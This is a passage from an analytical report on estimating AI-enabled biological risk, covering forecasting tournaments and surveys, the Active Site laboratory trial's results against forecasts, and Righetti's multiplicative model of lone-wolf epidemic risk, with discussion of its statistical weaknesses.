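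Righetti thinks researchers can overcome these difficulties and should start testing designs now. Active Site has suggested extending its method to doctoral students, who are easier to recruit than established scientists and could still provide the first experimental evidence of how much AI helps trained people with laboratory work.

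## Forecasting the chance of a human-caused epidemic

A laboratory trial can measure how many novices complete a task but not how likely an epidemic is, so people have to estimate that probability from whatever evidence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to get accurate predictions from groups, has run the main forecasting studies on biological risk from AI. It usually surveys both experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions.

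Older predictions about weapons of mass destruction show why the method needs care. Righetti recounts the Lugar survey of 2005, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50 per cent. Three years later an American commission wrote that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the commission's only justification for this, in over 100 pages, was that it had talked to many experts.

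Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, asked 59 specialists how likely it was that a biological attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. Their answers ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, so the average of 57.5 per cent does not reflect a consensus. No such attack was publicly known by 2025, but this does not refute the average, because an event with that probability fails to happen more than two times in five.

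### From a question to a probability

A forecasting study starts with an event that people can later agree did or did not happen. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with the standard remedy for vague predictions, which is to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. "A human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028" meets this standard much better than "a serious biological incident", which is too vague, though investigators might still disagree about the epidemic's cause. For one set of questions about laboratory escapes, the institute planned to ask a panel how likely each outbreak was to have come from a laboratory. An outbreak judged 30 per cent likely to have come from one would count as 0.3 of an event.

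A forecast can depend more on how the event is defined than on who makes the forecast. A panel of 272 experts convened by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged weapons and cyberattacks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That is far above any figure in the epidemic studies, but the panel's definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that did that much damage and killed nobody would count.

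Next, the organisers choose the forecasters. Experts know the biology or the security problem, and superforecasters have practice in turning mixed evidence into a probability. Each person first gives a baseline probability, with nothing assumed, and then conditional forecasts, which assume that some other stated event has happened, such as a model reaching a certain score. In many studies, the forecasters then see one another's numbers and reasons and can revise their own forecasts.

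The organisers usually report the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order. If five people say 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 20 per cent, the median is 0.3 per cent, while the mean is 4.3 per cent, almost entirely because of one person's answer. Using the median is safer if that person is careless, but it disregards the most useful answer if that person is the only one who has understood the danger.

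Finally, they score the forecasts whose outcomes are known. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happened gets (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute first tried this on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and related subjects. They forecast alone, then joined teams that debated the forecasts and wrote down the best arguments for higher and lower ones. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. *Announcing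 "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that they mostly couldn't.

Fourteen questions concerned biology. The organisers asked about the gravest possibilities only in surveys before and after the tournament, and kept them out of the team discussions because written arguments might have helped someone plan an attack. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, gives the final medians. Superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8 per cent, and biorisk experts put it at 3 per cent. For human extinction from such a pathogen, the figures were 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent.

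The experts' numbers come from very few people. Fourteen participants counted as biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. The institute had recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams says they are unlikely to be representative of the field.

The teams' notes show that forecasters disagreed about whether the base rate for bioweapons should include failed attempts and suspected uses, or only confirmed uses. Most counted only events that met the question's criteria, which usually gave a base rate of zero. The exception was the question about a state attack that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan used biological weapons against China during the Second World War.

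Many participants thought that biological weapons were bad weapons because they were expensive, hard to develop and impossible to aim. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent, and that a group hoping to kill everyone wouldn't need to aim. Most teams expected technology to enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one that was both lethal and contagious enough.

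Oddly, the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and bioweapons use, although their overall estimates were far apart. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate with their forecasts for each route. The experts may also have been considering a route that no question covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

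Converting the tournament's forecasts into yearly rates gives another reason for caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates the annual risk implied by the forecasts of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent of the world's population. The experts' forecasts imply a risk of 0.18 per cent a year until 2030, 0.35 per cent from then until 2050, and 0.05 per cent for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' rate stays between 0.04 and 0.06 per cent throughout. The experts may have expected a dangerous few decades followed by a much safer period, or they may have written down plausible totals for 2030, 2050 and 2100 without working out what they implied for the years in between.

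Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have reached their deadlines, and the institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The group's median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

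Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when AI systems achieved it.

The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. They found practically no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about catastrophe, so these scores cannot settle the disagreement about engineered pathogens.

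### What the 2025 study asked

Participants in the tournament gave all-things-considered forecasts, so they had to guess what governments and companies would do. Williams recommended asking conditional questions as well, and the institute's next study of biological risk consisted almost entirely of them. It surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the experts, 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate.

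*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which the institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert forecast was 0.3 per cent. The participants then considered 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached a stated level of ability by early 2026. The median expert forecast rose to 1.5 per cent in the scenario where a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

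Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio tested teams of virologists to set the standard, they found that OpenAI's o3 already met it in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another of its scenarios, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

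TIME reported the study under the headline *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. The headline's claim follows only if the experts would have given the same answer after the assumption came true, and there are good reasons to doubt they would.

A conditional forecast describes what the world would probably be like if an event happened, without isolating what the event would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates this with an election. If a bad economy makes voters turn to the opposition, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy the following year, even if the new government does no harm. Similarly, experts who expected the virology result after 2030 might take its arrival by 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing fast in every way. Their 1.5 per cent would then include the danger from progress in planning, laboratory automation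 and other areas. When the result did arrive, they could instead decide that the test was easier than they had thought.

The institute's newer panel partly avoids this problem by basing its forecasts on assumptions about AI progress as a whole. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's mid-2026 forecasts of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity. The median expert gave this a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030 if progress was slow and 1 per cent if it was rapid. The corresponding figures for 2050 were 1 and 5 per cent. These forecasts cover every kind of AI catastrophe, so they do not show how much of the risk experts attribute to biology.

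#### The effect of safeguards

Experts in the 2025 study also forecast the annual risk if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median forecast was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent with two kinds of safeguard in place, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The first was keeping the leading models closed and protecting them against jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. The second was legally requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

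The 0.4 per cent forecast is encouraging, but it applies only if both safeguards exist and work. Companies had no legal duty to screen when the study appeared, according to TIME. Open-weight models, which fall outside the first safeguard, already score about as high as the best closed ones on the virology test.

The forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. If half of all non-experts could make influenza, far more people could start an epidemic than if a model did well on a troubleshooting test. Yet the experts' median forecast for the chance of an epidemic was 1.25 per cent in the first scenario and 1.5 per cent in the second. With only 46 participants, the order of the two medians may be due to chance, but the first should have been much higher. This suggests that many participants multiplied their baseline by a reasonable-looking number without working through what each scenario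 would mean.

### Predicting the Active Site trial

Later in 2025 the institute could compare forecasts with a real result. While the Active Site laboratory trial was under way or awaiting analysis, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete its three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Number | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
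| Virology experts | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All, including 30 biosecurity experts | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | – | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected LLMs to more than double the success rate, but the LLMs made no detectable difference. Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, who know the work best. One plausible explanation is that people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was to learn. However, the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers to see how much chance could affect the ranking, the order stayed the same more than 75 per cent of the time.

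Forecasters expected models to take much longer than they did to match a team of virologists on the virology test, and to help novices much more than they did in the laboratory trial. Both mistakes could come from believing that a written test is close to real work. Someone who believes this will expect the test to be hard for a model and a model that passes to be very useful. If so, the forecasters behind the fivefold rise in the 2025 study probably gave too much weight to a test score.

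#### How the result changed the risk forecasts

The same 77 people forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median forecast was 0.3 per cent. A quarter said 0.005 per cent (one in 20,000) or less, and another quarter said 1 per cent or more. The upper figure is 200 times the lower one, so the disagreement within the panel was far larger than the fivefold change that made headlines.

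By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, models had met the virology standard, and SecureBio had said so publicly. If forecasters had followed the earlier panel's reasoning, their median baseline should have been nearer 1.5 per cent. It was 0.3 per cent, the same as in the earlier study, although the new survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly.

The comparison is imperfect because the second panel had a different mix of people. Some of its members may also have thought that the safeguards developers had added by then cancelled out the extra risk, which would fit the earlier panel's estimate of 0.4 per cent. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that experts raised their estimates fivefold when the condition came true. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a much better test.

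Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

A modest change in the forecast is reasonable because the trial covered a few laboratory tasks, and the danger also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and what better models will be able to do by 2028. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters changed their estimates of the chance that novices could make a virus from start to finish much more than they changed their estimates of the chance of an outbreak.

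The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast for the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5 per cent without them, a fivefold uplift, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks. They thus expected the risk to rise more slowly than novices' success, presumably because most people who gained the skill would never try to use it.

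The panel had originally expected the models of mid-2025 to have a success rate of 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent considered here, yet its outbreak forecast at that time was only 0.3 per cent. The two forecasts are consistent if a jump from 5 to 25 per cent within a year would be a sign of very fast progress and the expected 27 per cent was not. They could also differ because people respond to the number given in the question.

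### Why a quiet decade proves little

Nobody will be able to check these risk forecasts the way Parry and colleagues checked the forecasts of the trial, because a decade without an epidemic is the most likely outcome whether the true risk is 0.3 or 1.5 per cent a year. The chance of such a decade is about 97 per cent (0.997¹⁰) at the lower risk and about 86 per cent (0.985¹⁰) at the higher. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should, after ten years without an epidemic, favour the lower one by only 53 to 47.

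At that pace, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1, and the risk would certainly not stay constant that long. A single epidemic would be more informative. It would be five times as likely under the higher figure, so it would raise the same person's confidence in that figure from 50 to 83 per cent. But at least 100,000 people would have died by then, and the cause might be in dispute.

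Scoring rules don't help to judge forecasts of such an unlikely event after a single year. If no epidemic occurs, a forecast of 0.3 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5 per cent gets 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, and a forecast of zero would get a perfect score of 0.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, considered this difficulty in *Rare Events* (2009), a study of attempts to predict terrorism. As quoted by the Cato Institute, JASON wrote that predictive models of rare events that have not occurred cannot be validated, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Some people had wanted to suspend the normal standards of scientific testing because the threat was urgent. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON called this misguided and recommended building on small successes that others could examine and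 reproduce.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, make a similar objection to forecasts that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue that people trust probabilities because most of the ones they see come from a tested method, but extinction forecasts do not. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the institute's own panels.

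An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a less extreme case than extinction. Natural epidemics have killed that many people, so forecasters have evidence about how diseases spread. They also have some history of laboratory escapes and failed weapons programmes to draw on. But nobody has tested how accurately forecasters can turn this evidence into a probability such as 0.3 per cent.

### What forecasters can check

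Researchers can still check forecasts of smaller or nearer events. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from the loss of 1,000 lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. The smaller disasters are common enough to observe, and researchers may learn something from them about the larger ones.

A laboratory technician died in Siberia in October 2026, apparently of plague. Astral Codex Ten's *Top Forecasters On The Plague* reports that Sentinel, a team of superforecasters, gave a 0.7 per cent chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months, with a range from 0.1 to 2 per cent. An AI forecasting system put the chance at 1 per cent. The system started from a base rate of 423 plague deaths reported by ten countries in seven years, with never more than 79 in one year.

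A single forecast of an unlikely event is no easier to verify than the forecast of a large epidemic, but a team can make hundreds of them. If a team gives 0.3 per cent to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about three should happen. If 15 happen, its small probabilities are too low. This test would show whether the team can tell one chance in 300 from one in 70, at least on ordinary questions, but not whether the skill carries over to an event with no precedent. The tournament's results are a reason not to assume that it does.

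AI progress may be the hardest part to forecast. In the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved maths problems, within the year, and AI has since solved one. Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from researchers in the field. One is that forecasters' misses on AI may amount to a single large error, because all AI abilities tend to rise together. The other is that the usual method of starting from a historical rate and adjusting it slightly may fail when the rate is changing. If the second explanation is right, forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics that start from historical rates will tend to be too low.

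AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which makes it easy to produce large numbers of forecasts. About a year before the article, however, the institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, which the biological studies depend on. Its researchers test causal forecasts with a computer strategy game because, unlike an epidemic, they can replay it from a saved position with one thing changed and see what difference that makes.

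### Anchoring, selection and mixed causes

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. A participant who has just written down a baseline of 0.3 per cent will probably treat each scenario as an adjustment to it. If the baseline is ten times too high, the conditional forecasts probably are too. The ratio of a conditional forecast to the baseline could then be more trustworthy than either number, but it is biased upward, because asking about a dangerous new ability encourages people to raise their estimate. There is some sign of this in the 2025 study, where several quite different abilities produced increases of about the same size.

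Letting forecasters see one another's answers can make anchoring worse. In the second round of the survey about the Active Site trial, the outbreak forecasts moved much closer together, which Parry and colleagues attribute to the trial's results and the chance to see other people's forecasts. Agreement is informative when it comes from new evidence, but it makes the estimate look more certain than it is when forecasters have only drifted towards the middle of the group. The published results do not separate these two effects.

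Selection is a problem with any small panel. The experts in the 2025 study included people from workshops and think tanks that deal with AI and biosecurity, and people often choose such work because they are worried. The choice of experts could change the forecast a great deal, as a comparison with the tournament shows. The tournament experts' forecasts implied a 0.18 per cent annual risk of an engineered pathogen that would kill more than 80 million people. The 2025 experts put the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 at only 0.3 per cent, though that threshold is far lower.

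The superforecasters have a different bias. They earned their reputation mostly by forecasting short-term political questions, and in the tournament they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

Parry and colleagues count both accidental and deliberate releases as human-caused, so a change in their total can understate a change in the risk of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of the 0.3 per cent comes from laboratory accidents, leaving 0.1 per cent for attacks. If AI then raises the total to 0.7 per cent entirely through attacks, the risk of an attack rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, while the total little more than doubles. The split also matters for policy, since safer laboratories mainly prevent accidents and refusing to help malicious users addresses only attacks. Separate forecasts for accidents and attacks would show the split, but they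 would require a longer survey and each would concern an even rarer event.

Defenders of these studies can answer that warnings without numbers are usually worse. If a developer warns that a model is "on the cusp" of helping novices, nobody can score the claim, and two officials can agree with it while imagining risks that differ by a factor of 100. Numerical forecasts make that difference visible. Without them, it would have been hard to notice that the influenza scenario and the virology score produced nearly the same forecast, or that most participants had expected to wait more than five years for something that took about two months.

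This defence works better for the parts of a forecast than for the total. Panels have now been tested on when models would reach a particular score and how much those models would help novices, and they got both wrong by a wide margin. Those errors matter when deciding how far to rely on the panels' estimates of an epidemic. Little evidence supports the level of 0.3 per cent a year beyond the agreement of two medians from panels run by the same institute. The findings about direction are more defensible. Most participants expect more capable models to raise the risk, and expect safeguards on models and on synthetic DNA to remove much of the increase.

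More parts of the forecasts can soon be checked. After learning the results of the Active Site trial, forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of novices with LLMs would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. The tournament's next group of questions can also be scored in 2030. A repeat trial in which 25 per cent succeeded would test the rule the panel's members have already stated, that such a result should more than double their estimate of the risk.

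## Combining scores, trials and forecasts into a risk estimate

Benchmark scores, trial results and forecasts come in different units, so analysts who want a single risk estimate have to link them in a chain. Every link needs assumptions, some about things that no test, trial or survey has measured.

### What each method costs and supports

| | Benchmark | Laboratory trial | Structured forecast |
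|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What can the model do by itself? | How many more people succeed with the model than without it? | How likely is a stated harm? |
| Unit of the result | Percentage of questions right, compared with experts | Percentage points, or a risk ratio | Probability per year |
| Time | Quick enough to repeat for every release | Over a year for the first large trial | A few months |
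| Cost | About $0.4 million (Virology Capabilities Test) to $2.9 million (LAB-Bench) | $1.9 million (Active Site) | $8,000 in fees for one 11-person review |
| Main source of error | Good written answers may not lead to practical help | Few participants succeed, and the models soon become outdated | Forecasters have little past data to check their judgement against |
| A positive result supports | The developer can no longer rule out the skill | The model helps these people with these tasks | Informed people think the danger is substantial |
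| A negative result supports | The model probably lacks the skill, if testers tried hard enough to bring it out | A very large effect is unlikely for these people, tasks and models | Informed people think the danger is small, though they may be wrong |

Righetti's essay for METR gives the costs of the benchmarks and the trial, though its figure for the Virology Capabilities Test is an estimate. LAB-Bench cost more than the Active Site trial. Rerunning a benchmark is cheap, but models overtake most benchmarks within months, so a developer that relies on benchmarks to rule out danger has to keep paying for new ones.

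Staffing was a bigger obstacle to the trial than money. Four people had to work on it for over a year, partly because nobody had run one like it before. Most of the costs are fixed, so giving some participants a different model adds little expense, though each group still has to be large enough to produce a clear result.

Forecasts are far cheaper. Righetti paid six specialists $1,000 each and five superforecasters $400 each to review his risk estimates, and advised them to spend about five hours on it. The $8,000 total doesn't include the work of building the risk model and the survey.

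Developers typically plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing its training, and four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The METR essay therefore proposes running large trials about every six months and benchmarks on each new model. The trials would check how benchmark scores relate to people's success in the laboratory. In a hypothetical example, trials might find that a model scoring 55 per cent on a virology test raises novices' success rate by two percentage points, and that one scoring 65 per cent raises it by eight. Developers would then have some basis for judging a new model that scores 60 per cent without waiting for another trial.

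The proposal assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than its scores suggested, the company can tighten the safeguards after accepting a somewhat higher risk for a few months. But it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The trials would also need more participants or easier tasks than the first one, which could not reliably detect even a doubling.

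### From capable people to expected deaths

The most detailed published attempt to turn a trial result into a risk is Righetti's model. It covers one threat, which he calls lone wolf epidemic terrorism: one to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, make a virus that goes on to kill more than 10,000 people within three years. Because it leaves out every other threat, he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. The model multiplies six quantities:

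number of people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness to try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic = expected deaths per year

Righetti counts only people who could afford to equip a small laboratory, and he divides them into three groups. About 2,600 people a year earn a doctorate in laboratory biology in the United States. He includes 16 years of these graduates, since the field used to be smaller and older skills go out of date. He assumes that 60 per cent could afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is nearly 90,000, which he raises to 150,000 after checking it against other sources. Similar steps give 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others.

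Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza if they had a working laboratory and didn't have to avoid the police. Some specialists told Righetti that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others said most novices could succeed with online resources. He estimated about 20 per cent for people with doctorates, 1 per cent for science graduates and 0.1 per cent or less for everyone else.

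These percentages depend heavily on persistence. Of the people who would spend a month on such a project, Righetti estimates that 32 per cent would spend three months, 16 per cent six months and 8 per cent a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median forecast of a graduate's chance of success was 0.8 per cent after three months and 7 per cent after a year. When the two sets of figures are combined, people who would work for at least six months account for 85 per cent of graduates' expected successes. A model that sped up the work could therefore have its largest effect by letting people succeed before they would have given up.

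Operational success covers what a well-equipped trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. In a database of terrorist attempts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon obtained one. Righetti uses a success rate of about two-thirds for people with doctorates and 26 per cent for the other groups. His results table labels these figures as the shares who would be caught or stopped, but its totals are correct only if they are the shares who would succeed. Elsewhere in the report he gives 33 and 50 per cent for graduates. Either figure would raise the final risk but not change its order of magnitude.

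Willingness is the share of people who would put at least a month into making such a weapon in a given year. Righetti's central values are 0.3 per million for people with doctorates, 0.03 for graduates and 0.01 for everyone else.

Righetti puts the chance that a release causes an epidemic at about 20 per cent. This estimate combines a 40 per cent chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks it and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads, which multiply to 16 per cent. He withholds most of his reasoning on security grounds, so outsiders cannot check it. Drawing on natural epidemics, he expects about 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic starts, with a 90 per cent range from 100,000 to 10 million.

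### What a ten-point rise adds

Righetti's main scenario starts with a hypothetical trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza virus within three months from 1 to 11 per cent. The scenario also assumes that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists would score 7 out of 9 on the RAND study's scale, about twice the score of that study's internet-only teams. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to about 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

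The table shows his central values before and after the change. The last row multiplies the values above it.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
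| Successful releases per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

Together, the three groups would cause about one release every 120 years before the change and one every 18 years after it. If a fifth of the releases cause an epidemic, the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.16 to 1.14 per cent. These results are close to Righetti's own, which come from simulations that draw each value at random from its range. People with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the releases before the change, but graduates account for 60 per cent after it.

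The ten-point rise is only one of several changes in the table. Righetti assumes that a model this useful would double the success rate of people with doctorates and multiply everyone else's by ten. He also doubles the willingness of graduates and everyone else, because more people may try something that looks feasible. The ten-point rise in graduates' laboratory success explains about a third of the increase in risk, and would alone bring the risk to about 0.47 per cent. The graduates' greater willingness adds another third, and the other two groups add the rest. Better attack plans add nothing to the calculation, because he assumes that they roughly offset the lower ability of the extra people who now get that far.

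Righetti's headline figures are an extra 12,000 deaths a year from an extra 0.85 percentage points of risk. They imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085), less than the 2.5 million he puts into the model. The figures differ because the headline ones are medians from the simulations, and he uses a lognormal distribution for deaths, whose long upper tail raises the mean above the median. For example, a lognormal distribution with a 90 per cent range from 100,000 to 10 million has a median of 1 million but a mean of about 2.7 million.

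"Expected deaths" normally means the average, which would be higher than the reported medians. If the simulated totals are also roughly lognormal, their ranges imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 in the scenario, around four times the medians. Most of the difference comes from a small chance that several assumed values are much too low at once.

#### Two published versions

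The abstract of Righetti's full report gives a rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, 12,000 expected deaths a year and about $100 billion in damage. The report's tables support these figures, so they are the ones to use. The web summary instead gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion, probably because it is based on an earlier draft.

The full report also gives the 0.1 and 0.6 per cent figures, but as the median estimates of the 11 people who reviewed the model. Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The six specialists among them expected AI to make far fewer additional people capable than Righetti did. Their median rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his estimate rose from 89,000 to 981,000.

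The reviewers' medians were mostly close to his, but this is weak confirmation because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered. Individual answers varied much more, and for several quantities some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap.

All these estimates assume that nobody responds to the new danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers a similar scenario, in which AI enables 10 per cent of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that scenario too, forecasters expected protected models and DNA screening to bring the risk back close to its baseline.

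### Putting the Active Site result into the model

The Active Site trial most closely resembles the trial in the scenario. Hong and colleagues report a confidence interval for the difference between the groups with an upper limit of a 6.9-percentage-point gain from LLMs, so a ten-point rise lies outside it.

The interval for the difference gives a better upper limit, 6.9 points, than the risk ratio does, because it allows for uncertainty in both groups. Multiplying the control group's 6.6 per cent success rate by the ratio's upper limit of 2.62 gives 17.3 per cent, a rise of 10.7 points. Using the upper limit of the pooled estimate for the core tasks, 2.35, gives a rise of 8.9 points. Both calculations treat the 6.6 per cent as exact, although it comes from only five people. A ratio as high as 2.62 is compatible with the data mainly if the control group's true rate was lower, in which case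 the rise in points would be smaller too.

The trial therefore makes a ten-point rise unlikely for its own participants, tasks and models, but it does not exclude Righetti's scenario, which differs in several ways:

- The scenario concerns graduates. Only 22 of the trial's 153 participants reported a bachelor's or master's degree.
- Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks, whereas the scenario allows three months.
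- They worked on separate, harmless tasks with the materials supplied. The scenario requires the whole process for an influenza virus.
- They used models from mid-2025, which were less accurate than the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined.

A ten-point rise in the trial would be less alarming than the same rise in the scenario, because the trial's tasks are easier. The trial could also miss help that a graduate would get today, because it was shorter and used older models.

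As an illustration, the table applies the model to the trial's results, though those differences still apply. It changes only graduates' laboratory success, except in the last row, and keeps Righetti's other central values.

| Assumed effect of AI | Graduates who could make the virus | Annual epidemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.16% |
| Pooled estimate for the core tasks (×1.32) | 1.3% | 0.17% |
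| Upper limit of that estimate (×2.35) | 2.4% | 0.20% |
| Upper limit of the measured difference (+6.9 points) | 7.9% | 0.38% |
| Ten-point rise alone | 11% | 0.47% |
| Full scenario, with all its changes | 11% | 1.14% |

The risk estimate depends mostly on whether AI multiplies the success rate on a harder task by the same factor as in the trial or adds the same number of percentage points. At the upper limits, multiplying barely changes the risk, while adding more than doubles it. Adding can't be right in general, because the trial's central result, a fall of 1.4 points, would take graduates' success rate below zero. Multiplying gives possible success rates, but it could understate the risk if AI removes an obstacle that now stops nearly everyone.

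Only another trial can establish how far success at the simpler tasks carries over. Most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected it to be strongly correlated with the ability to make influenza virus, but that is a judgement and is not enough to choose between the two calculations. A trial of the scenario itself would need about 130 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 11 per cent. It would be harder to find a safe task that is as difficult as the real one.

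The forecasts offer a rough check on Righetti's model. When Parry and colleagues' panel assumed success rates of 25 per cent with LLMs and 5 per cent without them, it raised its outbreak estimate by 0.4 percentage points. If graduates' success rate rises by the same 20 points in the model and nothing else changes, the risk rises by about 0.6 points, from 0.16 to 0.79 per cent.

The two increases are similar, although the panel also counted laboratory accidents and set a higher threshold for harm. They are not fully independent, because Righetti chose some of his values using an earlier survey by the same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute. That survey's estimate of a fivefold rise in risk started from a benchmark result, so it did not account for how much the model would help anyone in a laboratory.

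### How many people would try

Willingness is the most uncertain of the quantities that determine the chance of an epidemic. Righetti's 90 per cent range for graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a factor of 100. His range for their laboratory success covers a factor of 40, and his range for the number of graduates only a factor of four. If the ranges are independent and compared on a logarithmic scale, willingness contributes about half of the uncertainty in the risk from graduates, and laboratory success about a third. The range for deaths per epidemic also covers a factor of 100, so it adds as much uncertainty as willingness to an estimate of deaths.

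An error in estimating willingness could easily be larger than the whole effect of AI. If every group were ten times less willing than Righetti assumes, the annual risk in his scenario would be about 0.11 per cent, below his estimate of the risk without the AI. If every group were ten times more willing, the risk without the AI would already be 1.6 per cent, above his estimate for the scenario with it. In both cases the AI would still raise the risk about sevenfold, so the proportional increase is somewhat more reliable than the level of risk. But the increase also depends on the guess that better AI would double willingness among people without doctorates.

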